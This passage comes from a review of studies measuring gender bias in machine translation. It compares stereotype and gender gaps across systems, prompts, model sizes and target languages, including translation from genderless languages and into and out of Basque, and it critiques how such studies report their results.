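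The best recent result comes from speech translation. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT, and included systems that first transcribe speech and then translate the text. The ones that translated with Tower+, a newer model from the Tower family, had stereotype and gender gaps near zero. A system that always used masculine forms or always followed stereotypes would not have both gaps near zero, but one that chose gender at random would, so accuracy should be reported with the gaps.

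Across all the systems in *Hearing to Translate*, the gender gap and the stereotype gap had a correlation of 0.54, so systems with a large gender gap tended to have a large stereotype gap too. Masculine defaults did not hide stereotyping often enough to reverse this pattern.

### Prompt, size and version

Prompt wording can change a language model's rank. Sant and colleagues tried several prompts with the chat version of Llama 2. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT.

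| Prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Five general example translations | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Five examples from MuST-SHE and an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Five invented examples with two workers and a pronoun | 46.6% | 49.8% |
| The same examples with brief reasoning steps | 58.8% | 65.0% |

The model improved when the prompt gave examples of women in stereotypically male jobs and the examples also showed, in a few short steps, how to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Examples without these steps did not help, nor did telling the model about bias. With the steps included, the model rose from seventh to second place out of eight in Catalan, ahead of Google Translate. The stereotype gap fell from 33.1 to 27.8 points in Catalan and from 32.0 to 22.1 in Spanish.

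Much of this gain was specific to WinoMT. Sant and colleagues chose the prompt by its WinoMT score, and its examples imitate WinoMT's sentences. Accuracy on Gold BUG rose by only 2.0 points in Catalan and 4.8 in Spanish, and the stereotype gap in Spanish grew slightly. On MuST-SHE, the gains were 0.3 points in Catalan and 1.0 in Spanish. General translation quality fell a little.

Asking for two versions of a translation can also affect the result. Sánchez and colleagues had Llama 2 write a masculine and a feminine translation of each sentence. When a pronoun shows the person's gender, the two versions should be the same. But in Spanish, 49.4 per cent of the masculine versions and 34.2 per cent of the feminine ones gave the person the right gender. The request for two genders seems to have overridden some of the pronouns.

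The effect of a prompt varies by model. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested four open models from English to French on sentences about 62 occupations, with each sentence in a masculine, a feminine and a gender-inclusive version. It used a plain request, a "moral" prompt that told the model it was free of gender bias, and a "linguistic" prompt that described inclusive French forms. The table shows how much higher the BLEU score was for the masculine sentences than for the feminine ones.

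| Model and parameters | Plain | Moral | Linguistic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Jourdan and colleagues conclude that more informative prompts narrowed the difference between women and men, but their scores do not support this consistently. The moral prompt widened it in three of the four models. The linguistic prompt narrowed it in three and widened it in Mistral.

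The largest model had the best translations and the largest difference in BLEU. In COMET, a neural quality score, the smallest model had the largest difference, at 1.3 points compared with 1.2 for the largest model. These results therefore do not show whether bias grows with model size. Five of every 13 English sentences also do not specify gender, so part of the difference reflects a preference for masculine forms rather than mistakes.

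Model size had a clearer effect on inclusive French. Under the plain prompt, each of the four models used inclusive forms in at most 5 of the 806 sentences that called for them. With both extra instructions, the largest model used them in 86 sentences and Mistral in 2.

Specialised training can matter more than size. *Translate With Care* (2025) examined which English pronouns systems used where the choice could show bias. GPT-4 used a gender-neutral pronoun in only 2.5 per cent of cases, while a version of the much older mBART, with extra training on data made for the same test, did so in 93.4 per cent. mBART had been trained specifically on this kind of sentence and GPT-4 had not, so the result does not show that mBART is the less biased translator in general.

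Versions matter for commercial systems too, because companies update them without changing the name. Google Translate's gender gap in Spanish on WinoMT was 23.4 points in 2019 and 2.2 points in the test by Sant and colleagues in 2024, while its stereotype gap went from 21.3 to 24.3 points. In the later test, it translated the gender of women almost as well as that of men overall, but it still did much better when a person's job fitted the stereotype.

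### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison has to identify the systems exactly. NLLB-200, for example, had 600 million parameters in the Italian study, 1.3 billion in the Catalan and Spanish one, and 3 billion in the comparison with Llama 2. Researchers should also report the test date for a commercial system, and the full prompt, including any examples, and the method of choosing words for a language model. Sant and colleagues had every model choose the most probable word at each step, so this method was the same for all of them. Researchers who search for a good prompt should do so on sentences that are not in the test set, since otherwise the model whose prompt was tuned most has an advantage.

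A comparison should report accuracy separately for women and men in male and female jobs. These four figures show whether a small stereotype gap arises because the system uses pronouns well or because it defaults to masculine forms, and readers can calculate most of the other gaps from them. The comparison should also give minimal pair accuracy and the share of masculine translations for sentences without a gender cue. To check whether the ranking holds beyond WinoMT, the systems should be run on at least one other test set, preferably of natural text with equal numbers in the four groups.

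A comparison should also report missing results. Llama 2 sometimes returned an incomplete answer or none, and Sánchez and colleagues left those sentences out for both systems. This meant both systems were scored on the same sentences, but it also removed some of Llama 2's failures from its score. The share of unreadable translations should be reported for the same reason, as the OPUS-MT result suggests.

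Finally, a ranking needs a margin of error. With 1,584 sentences of each type, sampling error in a WinoMT stereotype gap is about three points either way, so the 1.1-point difference between OPUS-MT and mBART in Italian is very weak evidence of a real difference. The true uncertainty is larger because the sentences repeat the same 40 occupations, and one badly translated job title can affect dozens of sentences. Since all systems translate the same sentences, researchers can estimate this uncertainty by drawing many random samples of occupations and recalculating the difference between two systems for each one.

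## Differences reported between target languages

For the same English sentences, scores can differ as much between target languages as between translation systems. In 2019, for example, Google Translate's stereotype gap on WinoMT was more than three times as large in Hebrew as in Russian. Later studies compared languages using other systems and sentences, and found only some of the early differences.

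### Job titles in ten languages

Stanovsky and colleagues used WinoMT to test four commercial systems in eight target languages, though Amazon did not offer Ukrainian. The table gives all three scores for Google and only the stereotype gap, ΔS, for the other three systems.

| Target language | Google accuracy | Google ΔG | Google ΔS | Microsoft ΔS | Amazon ΔS | SYSTRAN ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
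| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 47.3 | 24.5 |
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 9.4 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 15.0 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 43.7 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 19.0 | 5.3 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30.2 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 43.6 | 10.8 | 11.8 | – | 12.9 |

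All four systems had their largest stereotype gap in Hebrew and their largest gender gap, ΔG, in Arabic, which belongs to the same language family as Hebrew.

Russian has one of the smallest stereotype gaps, but that measure alone makes it look fairer than it is. Google gave the right gender in only 37.7 per cent of Russian translations, against 53.7 per cent of Hebrew ones, and its gender gap was 36.8 points in Russian and 7.9 in Hebrew. For all four systems, languages with larger gender gaps tended to have smaller stereotype gaps (correlations between −0.6 and −0.8). When a system defaulted more strongly to masculine forms, the job's stereotype made less difference to its score.

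A second experiment suggests that stereotypes did influence the Russian output. Stanovsky and colleagues put "handsome" before every man's job title and "pretty" before every woman's. Google's accuracy rose by 11.2 points in Russian, 10.4 in Spanish and 4.5 in Ukrainian. The adjectives helped about as much in Russian as in Spanish, although the stereotype gap in Russian was only half the size of the Spanish one.

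The stereotype gap in German depends heavily on the system. Google's was among its smallest for any target language, while Microsoft's, at 30.2 points, was its second largest. Microsoft also had its highest accuracy in German, at 74.1 per cent. Two research systems of the time had stereotype gaps of 8.4 points in German and 16.1 in French.

All of these systems are now out of date. By 2024, for example, Google's gender gap in Spanish had almost disappeared, though its stereotype gap had not.

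Kocmi and colleagues added Czech and Polish in 2020, when they tested systems entered in the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Six of the systems translated into all four languages tested. Their average scores were as follows.

| Target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 63.8% | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| Polish | 59.8% | 28.0 | 23.1 |
| German | 71.1% | 2.5 | 14.3 |
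| Russian | 41.4% | 30.1 | 11.6 |

Russian again has the lowest accuracy and the smallest stereotype gap, and all six systems had a smaller gap in Russian than in Czech. The software could not read roughly 13 per cent of the Russian genders, which lowers both the accuracy and the gap. If these were like the rest, leaving them out would raise the gap only to about 13 points.

Individual systems varied widely around these averages. In Polish, the stereotype gap ranged from 4.3 points, for a system with a gender gap of 50.3 points, to 35.1 points, for one with a gender gap of 16.0 points. The most accurate entry in any language was a Czech system trained on whole documents. It gave the right gender in 83.6 per cent of sentences and had a gender gap of 2.2 points, but its stereotype gap was still 22.7 points.

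Kocmi and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between accuracy and the stereotype gap among systems entered in 2020. Systems with poor general translation quality made more of their mistakes on women, while better systems made more of theirs on people whose gender did not fit the stereotype of their job. A target language with better systems can therefore show a larger stereotype gap than one with poor systems. Newer systems have since replaced the 2020 entries.

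### The same comparison on natural sentences

Levy and colleagues translated BUG, their large collection of natural sentences, into eight languages with three open models: OPUS-MT, mBART50 (a version of mBART that covers 50 languages) and the smallest M2M-100 (418 million parameters). The table shows the stereotype gaps.

| Target language | OPUS-MT | mBART50 | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 23.6 | 21.7 | 20.4 |
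| Hebrew | 24.3 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Italian | 19.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| German | 15.2 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| Ukrainian | 17.3 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Spanish | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Arabic | 12.4 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 17.3 | 12.6 | 13.9 |

Czech, Hebrew and Italian have the three largest gaps for every model, though the language with the largest gap is different for each model. The order of the other five languages varies by model. Russian has the smallest gap for mBART50 and M2M-100 but is tied for the fourth largest for OPUS-MT. Arabic has the smallest gap for OPUS-MT and the fifth largest for M2M-100.

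Levy and colleagues write that Hebrew had the largest stereotype gap, in line with earlier work, but in their figures this is true only for OPUS-MT. Their similar remark about Russian and the gender gap is correct for all three models. Arabic, which had the largest gender gap for every commercial system in 2019, had the smallest for OPUS-MT.

The languages also differ less than they did on WinoMT. The largest and smallest stereotype gaps are 7 to 12 points apart, depending on the model, compared with 27 points for Google in 2019. The trade-off with the gender gap is also weaker, with a correlation across languages of about −0.65 for mBART50, −0.3 for M2M-100 and +0.2 for OPUS-MT. The difference may arise because BUG contains more men than women, so a masculine default can widen the stereotype gap.

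The three models tested predate the use of large language models for translation. Meta, which developed two of them, M2M-100 and mBART50, has since released NLLB-200.

### Character and behaviour in nine Slavic languages

Pikuliak and colleagues translated GEST, whose sentences leave the speaker's gender open, into nine Slavic languages with Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. Not every system supported every language, so they used 32 combinations of system and language.

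Almost all of the 32 favoured masculine forms, and all had a stereotype rate, f_s, above zero. Amazon had the strongest masculine default overall, followed by Google. Amazon's masculine rate, f_m, was above 0.8 in most languages.

The results show the same trade-off as WinoMT, as combinations with a lower masculine rate tended to have a higher stereotype rate. The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose a system uses feminine forms only for female stereotypes. Then p_m is 1, and the two scores must satisfy

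f_s = 2 × (1 − f_m)

Pikuliak and colleagues describe many of the results as close to the highest stereotype rate that the masculine rate allows. Google's Polish output had a masculine rate of 0.70, which would allow a stereotype rate of 0.60, but its actual stereotype rate was 0.25. Google used feminine forms for about 43 per cent of the sentences with female stereotypes and 18 per cent of those with male ones, so its use of the feminine followed the stereotypes only loosely.

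The language with the most stereotyping varies by system. The following scores come from the masculine rates that Pikuliak and colleagues report for the 16 stereotypes.

| Target language | Google f_m | Google f_s | NLLB-200 f_m | NLLB-200 f_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Slovak | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Ukrainian | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

Google's stereotype rate was twice as high in Croatian as in Ukrainian. For NLLB-200, Ukrainian had the highest stereotype rate of the three target languages. Amazon had a stereotype rate of 0.07 and a masculine rate of 0.89 in both Croatian and Ukrainian.

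Only Amazon's translations into Russian used more feminine forms than masculine ones. The masculine rate was 0.43, less than half of Amazon's rate in Ukrainian, although the two languages are closely related and mark a speaker's gender in much the same way. Amazon's Russian translations still varied by stereotype, with masculine forms in 73 per cent of the sentences about men as leaders and 14 per cent of those about women as beautiful. For the sentences about women as beautiful, NLLB-200 used masculine forms in 31 per cent of its Russian translations and Google in 58 per cent.

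The stereotypes' ranking from most feminine to most masculine varied much less than their strength. "Women are beautiful" was the most feminine of the 16 in 31 of the 32 combinations, usually followed by "women are neat and diligent". The stereotypes about leadership and professionalism were the most masculine. Unexpectedly, sentences meant to express the stereotype that men are sexual tended to receive feminine forms. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to associate sexual language with women because people often sexualise women.

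The nine languages belong to three branches of the Slavic family and use the Latin alphabet, the Cyrillic alphabet or both. Pikuliak and colleagues found no consistent relation between a language's branch or script and its scores. Nine languages are too few to rule out a weak relation, but Amazon's scores for Russian and Ukrainian differ widely even though the two languages share both a branch and a script. The commercial systems have changed since this test, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

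### NLLB-200 on descriptions of people

*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) makes a much wider comparison. It uses 325 sentences from HolisticBias, an English set that combines fixed sentence patterns with words describing people. These sentences use three patterns, such as "I have friends who are [descriptor] people", and 118 descriptors covering 13 subjects, including age, religion and disability. Professional translators put the sentences into 50 languages and wrote separate masculine and feminine versions where the language required them. After translators from other companies reviewed the results, the multilingual dataset contained 20,459 sentences.

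Fifteen of the languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Japanese, needed no separate versions for these patterns. Costa-jussà and colleagues also left out nine others with fewer than 100 masculine translations, which left 26 to compare. They tested NLLB-200. The paper gives the model's size as 3 billion parameters but links to a version with 600 million.

Translations out of English scored higher on average against the masculine references than against the feminine ones. The average difference was more than 8 points in spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts matching pieces of words. The largest differences were in Arabic (26.4 points), Spanish (22.6), Slovak (17.6) and Catalan (16.5). In Czech and Thai, the feminine references gave slightly higher scores.

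The English sentences do not specify gender, so these differences show a preference for masculine forms rather than mistakes. Accepting either reference raised the average score by only 0.7 points over the masculine references alone, so few translations matched the feminine reference better. Some of those few followed a stereotype. NLLB-200 translated "I'm a homemaker" into Spanish with the feminine "una ama de casa", but "I'm an alcoholic" with the masculine "un alcohólico".

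The size of the difference is a poor basis for ranking languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a neutral version wherever a sentence had no masculine or feminine one, so a language with separate versions for only a third of the sentences can show a much smaller difference than one with separate versions for all of them. The word "friends" is another problem, because a translator might choose a masculine plural such as Spanish "amigos" to refer to a mixed group.

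In translation into English, the masculine and feminine source sentences have the same reference, so a system that handles both equally well should score the same on each. NLLB-200 scored 3.8 spBLEU points higher on average for the masculine sources. The difference was 24 points for Arabic, 14.9 for Latvian and 13.4 for Swedish. The exceptions were Lithuanian, Thai, Czech, Dutch and German, where feminine scores were slightly higher or about equal.

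Here the lower scores do reflect worse translations. NLLB-200 correctly translated the Spanish for "I have orphan friends" when it used the masculine "amigos huérfanos", but translated the feminine version, with "amigas huérfanas", as "I have friends who are widows".

The test also covered language pairs without English, and the results depended on the direction of translation. Thai to Arabic had one of the largest differences between masculine and feminine sentences, while Arabic to Thai had a much smaller one. A score for Arabic or Thai is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the language was the source or the target.

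In 2024, the dataset became the basis of a shared task, a public test to which any research group can submit a system. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti et al., 2025) then introduced a far larger successor and corrected a flaw in the original. For example, "I am a wealthy person" becomes "Soy una persona rica" in Spanish. The adjective is feminine because the noun "persona" is always feminine, so the translation doesn't show whether a system favors masculine or feminine forms. The new gender test includes only English sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine translation.

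To reduce the cost, translators worked on sentence patterns, nouns and descriptors separately, and a program combined them with the right grammatical endings. From the parts for "It is hard to be a deaf kid", it can assemble both "Es difícil ser una piba sorda" and "Es difícil ser un pibe sordo". The first release has about 6 million sentences in eight languages, including English. The method needs changes for some languages. German adjective endings vary with the words before them, and some Thai plurals came out with a repeated word.

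Tan and colleagues tested NLLB-200 again, this time with French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, using chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. Translations into English scored 3.88 points higher for masculine sources, and translations out of English scored 12.24 points higher against masculine references. The first figure is close to the 3.8 points reported in 2023 only by coincidence, since the two studies used different measures and languages. Both studies found a masculine advantage in each direction, and a larger one out of English, where the system has to choose a gender.

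Both datasets measure the masculine default and differences in translation quality between sentences about women and men. They cannot be used to calculate a stereotype gap like WinoMT's, because their sentences are not divided into pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves.

### Language models in seven languages

In the 2025 HALF study, Mekky and colleagues tested eight language models on WinoMT. The table shows the stereotype gaps they reported, in percentage points of accuracy.

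| Model | Arabic | French | German | Italian | Russian | Spanish | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 15.3 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19.4 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.7 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 37.3 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
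| Llama, 3 billion | 45.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 37.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 51.1 | 29.5 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 47.1 | 27.9 | 48.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 57.3 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 39.1 | 55.1 |

Arabic has the largest gap for GPT-4.1-mini and the three Llama models, and ties with Russian for the largest for GPT-4.1. Mekky and colleagues describe Arabic as the language with the most bias for every model, but it has the smallest gap for Claude 4 and ties for the smallest for DeepSeek-V3, while o4-mini's largest gap is in German. Spanish has the smallest gap, or ties for it, in six of the eight models.

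The target language makes little difference for some of the stronger models. Across the seven target languages, the gap varies by 2.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, 4.3 for Claude 4 and 4.8 for GPT-4.1. The test used 2,000 sentences, so sampling error alone could produce differences of about four points. For the Llama models, the gap varies by 14 to 23 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

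In this test, results vary more between models than between languages. The models' averages across languages range from 15 points for o4-mini to 50 for the largest Llama, while the languages' averages across models range from 26 points for Spanish to 36 for Arabic. This contrast is partly due to the selection of models, which includes both small open models and what were then leading commercial ones.

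Every model has a larger gap in Russian than the commercial systems had in 2019, but the models are not necessarily worse, because the earlier systems' small gaps came with low accuracy and a strong masculine default. The results by language for the language models include neither accuracy nor a gender gap, so o4-mini's 12.1 points could also come from a masculine default. These scores may not apply to the newer versions of the commercial models released since.

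### Patterns that recur

Some stereotyping appears in every language and system in these tests. WinoMT, the WMT evaluation, BUG, GEST and HALF together report stereotype scores for 192 combinations of system and target language, and all 192 are above zero. Some scores are small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone would also have produced negative scores.

The preference for masculine forms is nearly as general. The first three studies report the gender gap for 104 combinations, and it is positive in 102 of them. Both exceptions are in German, where Microsoft had a gap of zero in 2019 and one WMT entry had a gap of −1.9. In GEST, masculine forms were the majority in 31 of 32 combinations, and NLLB-200 favoured them on average in both HolisticBias studies.

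Hebrew and Czech both had large stereotype gaps on WinoMT and BUG. These results come from seven named systems for Hebrew and a larger group for Czech, all from 2021 or earlier. Neither GEST nor HALF covers Hebrew. Google's stereotype rate for Czech on GEST was only 0.10, so the Czech result for job titles does not extend to sentences about character.

Russian had a small stereotype gap and a large gender gap in both WinoMT evaluations and for two of the three models on BUG. This pattern did not hold on newer tests. On GEST, NLLB-200 had a higher stereotype rate in Russian (0.26) than in Croatian, Slovak or Ukrainian. On HALF, Russian tied for the largest gap when GPT-4.1 translated and for the smallest when o4-mini did.

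Related languages often have quite different scores. On WinoMT, the scores for Hebrew and Arabic were far apart in 2019, as were those for Russian and the other two Slavic languages in 2020. GEST found no consistent link within the Slavic family. A result for one language is therefore weak evidence about a related language, even when the same company's system translates into both.

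## Translating from languages other than English

English usually shows a person's gender through a pronoun, if at all. A Turkish sentence may not show gender at all, while a German one can mark it on the article, the noun and the pronoun. The source language therefore determines whether a translation can get someone's gender wrong, and so what a test can measure.

### From genderless languages into English

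Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, took 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics and put each into a simple sentence meaning "he or she is a [job]" in 12 languages. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and leaves out neutral pronouns and translations with no identifiable pronoun.

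| Source language | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | None found | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 38% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 37% |
| Bengali | 16.8% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 19.8% | 31% |
| Estonian | 17.4% | 72.2% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 19% |
| Swahili | 14.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 15% |
| Armenian | 10.0% | 82.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 11% |
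| Chinese | 6.0% | 51.7% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 10% |
| Basque | 0.4% | 5.5% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 7% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 4% |
| Malay | 3.8% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 4% |
| Yoruba | 1.2% | 48.2% | 38.4% | 12.3% | 2% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 66.9% | 24.4% | 8.6% | 0% |

Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones in translations from every language, but the shares vary widely. Much of the variation probably comes from the test sentences. The Basque sentence, "[job] bat da", contains no pronoun, so Google Translate had to add a subject, usually a neutral one. The Japanese sentence begins with "that person", which can be translated into English without specifying a gender, and Turkish "o" can also mean "it" or "that". Written Chinese has different characters for "he" and "she", so the template uses their shared pronunciation, "ta", in Roman letters, although people don't normally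 write Chinese that way. Bengali has several words for "he or she" that differ in distance and politeness, so Prates and colleagues needed six versions of the sentence.

When Google assigned a gender in translating a Basque sentence, it was masculine 93 per cent of the time, so the masculine share of 5.5 per cent for Basque is not evidence of fairness.

Neutral pronouns cannot explain the difference between Malay and Finnish, since Google rarely used them for either. Job titles may account for some of the Hungarian figure. The example sentence for a nurse uses "ápolónő", which ends in the Hungarian word for "woman", so "she" is the correct translation. But Finnish has almost the same feminine share, and its usual word for nurse marks no gender. Prates and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but they did not test this. The amount and kind of training data for each language could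 matter just as much.

The type of job also affected the pronoun. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 4.2 per cent of translations were feminine and 71.6 per cent masculine. For healthcare jobs, 23.3 per cent were feminine and 49.6 per cent masculine. Translations from Finnish and Hungarian used "she" more often than "he" for healthcare jobs.

### What Google has changed

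In December 2018, three months after the study appeared online, Google announced that it would now translate the Turkish "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". At first, the feature covered phrases and sentences translated from Turkish to English, and single words translated from English to French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For sentences, the system detected whether the input was gender-neutral, generated a feminine and a masculine translation, and checked them. Google later extended this method to sentences translated from English to Spanish.

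According to Google's help page *Get gendered translations*, the feature offers both versions for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. In June 2026, according to Google, it still did not work with every Google Translate option. Longer inputs can also produce only one version. *It Wasn't He* (Cabrera Pérez, 2023) shows a set of Hungarian sentences that Google Translate turned into English in August 2022, with "he" for a politician and "she" for a kindergarten teacher. The Finnish examples from February 2025, about a doctor and a nurse, show the same pattern.

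*Translate With Care* tested newer systems on Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each sentence mentions a woman and a man, then uses a genderless pronoun that could refer to either. A Finnish example describes a Muslim king and a Christian queen, one of whom "is helpful and kind". All the systems preferred masculine pronouns where stereotypes could influence the choice. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. The reference translation uses "one" for the unidentified person, which is unusual in English, so this ratio is more informative than the systems' very low accuracy on such sentences.

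In other sentences, the context points to one person. If Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music, Isabella is presumably the one who wants to be a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the expected pronoun in 89.3 per cent of these sentences, Google Translate in 55.5 per cent and the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 in 22.2 per cent. The low scores partly reflect omissions, since systems left out as much as 32 per cent of the text in this category. GPT-4 could therefore use context well, but it still favoured men in sentences without any. All of these systems predate the current generation of language models.

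### What to compare the result with

Prates and colleagues assume that a translator may reflect inequality in the workforce but should not exaggerate it, so they do not expect an even split between "he" and "she". In US statistics, women held an average of 35.9 per cent of positions in the jobs the researchers tested, but only 11.8 per cent of all translations used a feminine pronoun. Leaving out translations with neutral or missing pronouns raises that share to 16.6 per cent, still less than half of women's share of positions.

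The comparison is harsh on a system that gives one answer per job. If women held 36 per cent of the positions in every job, a translator that followed the majority each time would never write "she". Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, therefore compare Google Translate with an "optimal" translator that always uses the pronoun of the majority. Its error, E_o, is the percentage of workers whom that pronoun does not fit. If E_t is the corresponding error for the system under test, the bias score is

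B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

If 60 per cent of workers in a job are women, the optimal translator writes "she" and has an error of 40. A system that writes "he" has an error of 60, so its bias is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. A system that writes "she" has a bias of 0.

This score has two weaknesses. First, it grows very quickly when nearly all workers in a job are of one gender. Writing "he" for a job that is 90 per cent female gives a score of 8, while the highest score in the study, 173, implies a job in which about 99.4 per cent of workers are of the same gender. Second, a score of 0 means only that the system agrees with the majority, so the score rewards a system for making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, which would count as stereotyping on most other tests.

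Farkas and Németh translated sentences about 742 jobs from Hungarian to English in April 2020. They left out titles that specify a gender, such as "színésznő" (actress). They used Google's document translation function to get a single pronoun for each sentence. The translations used "he" for 79 per cent of the jobs and "she" for 21 per cent, a lower share of "she" than Prates and colleagues found for Hungarian. Excluding feminine titles may be one reason, though the job lists and dates also differed.

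The study compared the pronouns with labour statistics from both countries, since Google Translate could have learned its associations from Hungarian or English text. It also surveyed 1,000 Hungarian adults about how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed. Each person rated 20 jobs on a six-point scale.

| Standard | Wrong pronouns overall | Wrong when "she" was expected | Wrong when "he" was expected |
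|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census, full list | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey, 100 jobs | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

Measured against the Hungarian census, the error rate for the 100 jobs in the survey is 30 per cent, so Google's pronouns were closer to public perception than to the actual workforce. Farkas and Németh find this plausible because a translation system learns from what people write, and perceptions change more slowly than employment. The respondents were not simply estimating the workforce, since only 20 per cent said they had judged by the proportion of men and women in a job, while 47 per cent said they had considered the physical abilities it requires.

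However, the masculine default could produce the same result. Judging by the error rates, respondents saw 66 of the 100 jobs as masculine, although Farkas and Németh had tried to choose equal numbers of male- and female-dominated jobs. A translator that always wrote "he" would be wrong for 34 per cent of the jobs when compared with the survey and about half when compared with the census. Its output would also seem closer to perception than to the census, even though it had learned nothing about any particular job.

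Small changes to the sentences also affected the pronouns. Starting a sentence with a capital letter or leaving out the Hungarian word for "a" could switch the gender. When adding an adjective had any effect, it nearly always favoured masculine pronouns. The share of feminine pronouns fell from 21 per cent to 16 per cent with "good" and to 9 per cent with "very bad". A bias rate for Hungarian therefore depends on the sentence pattern as well as the standard used.

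### Into and out of Basque

Murillo and colleagues applied the workforce standard to newer systems in 2026. They built WinoMTeus, a Basque version of WinoMT with 1,827 sentences about 78 occupations. GPT-4o drafted the translation, and the researchers corrected it and adapted it to Basque life, for example by changing currencies and emergency numbers. English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" become identical in Basque, so the researchers kept one of each pair. The systems then translated the sentences into Spanish and French, which require a gender for most of the jobs.

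For each system, Murillo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the share of an occupation's translations that were feminine and the share of its workers in the Basque Country who were women. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares rise together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The table shows seven of the 15 systems.

| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
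| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa, 70 billion | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Latxa is a version of Llama with additional training in Basque, which evidently brought its choice of gendered forms closer to the gender makeup of the local workforce. This is not an improvement by every standard, because a higher correlation means the model links feminine forms more closely to the jobs that women usually do.

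Every system used too many masculine forms, however high its correlation. Housekeepers in the Basque Country are 96.5 per cent women, but judging by the average scores, about 85 per cent of the Spanish translations and 90 per cent of the French ones were masculine. Tailors, who are 92.7 per cent women, were masculine in about 98 per cent of the Spanish translations, though this may be partly because "sastre" has no common feminine form. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently translated as mainly feminine. Most apparent overuse of feminine forms came from errors, such as translating "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the police force.

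A translation into Basque usually cannot give a person the wrong gender, so Murillo and colleagues tested its quality instead. Their dataset, FLORES+Gender, has 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from a standard translation test, each in a masculine and a feminine version. They created these versions by replacing names and other gendered words, and adjusted the Basque reference translations to match.

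Whether the source sentence was masculine or feminine made little difference to translation quality. Of the 60 comparisons (15 systems, two source languages and two quality measures), five were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about three. The direction of the differences also varied. Batua, a Basque translation service, did slightly better on masculine sentences from Spanish, while NLLB-200 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on feminine sentences from English.

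There is weak evidence that gender affects translation quality when Spanish uses the masculine for people in general, as in "los parisinos" (Parisians). Three systems lost some quality when the sentence used the feminine "las parisinas" instead, perhaps because such sentences are rarer in their training data. Translations into Basque do not show the large masculine preference found in translations out of it.

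### When the source marks gender openly

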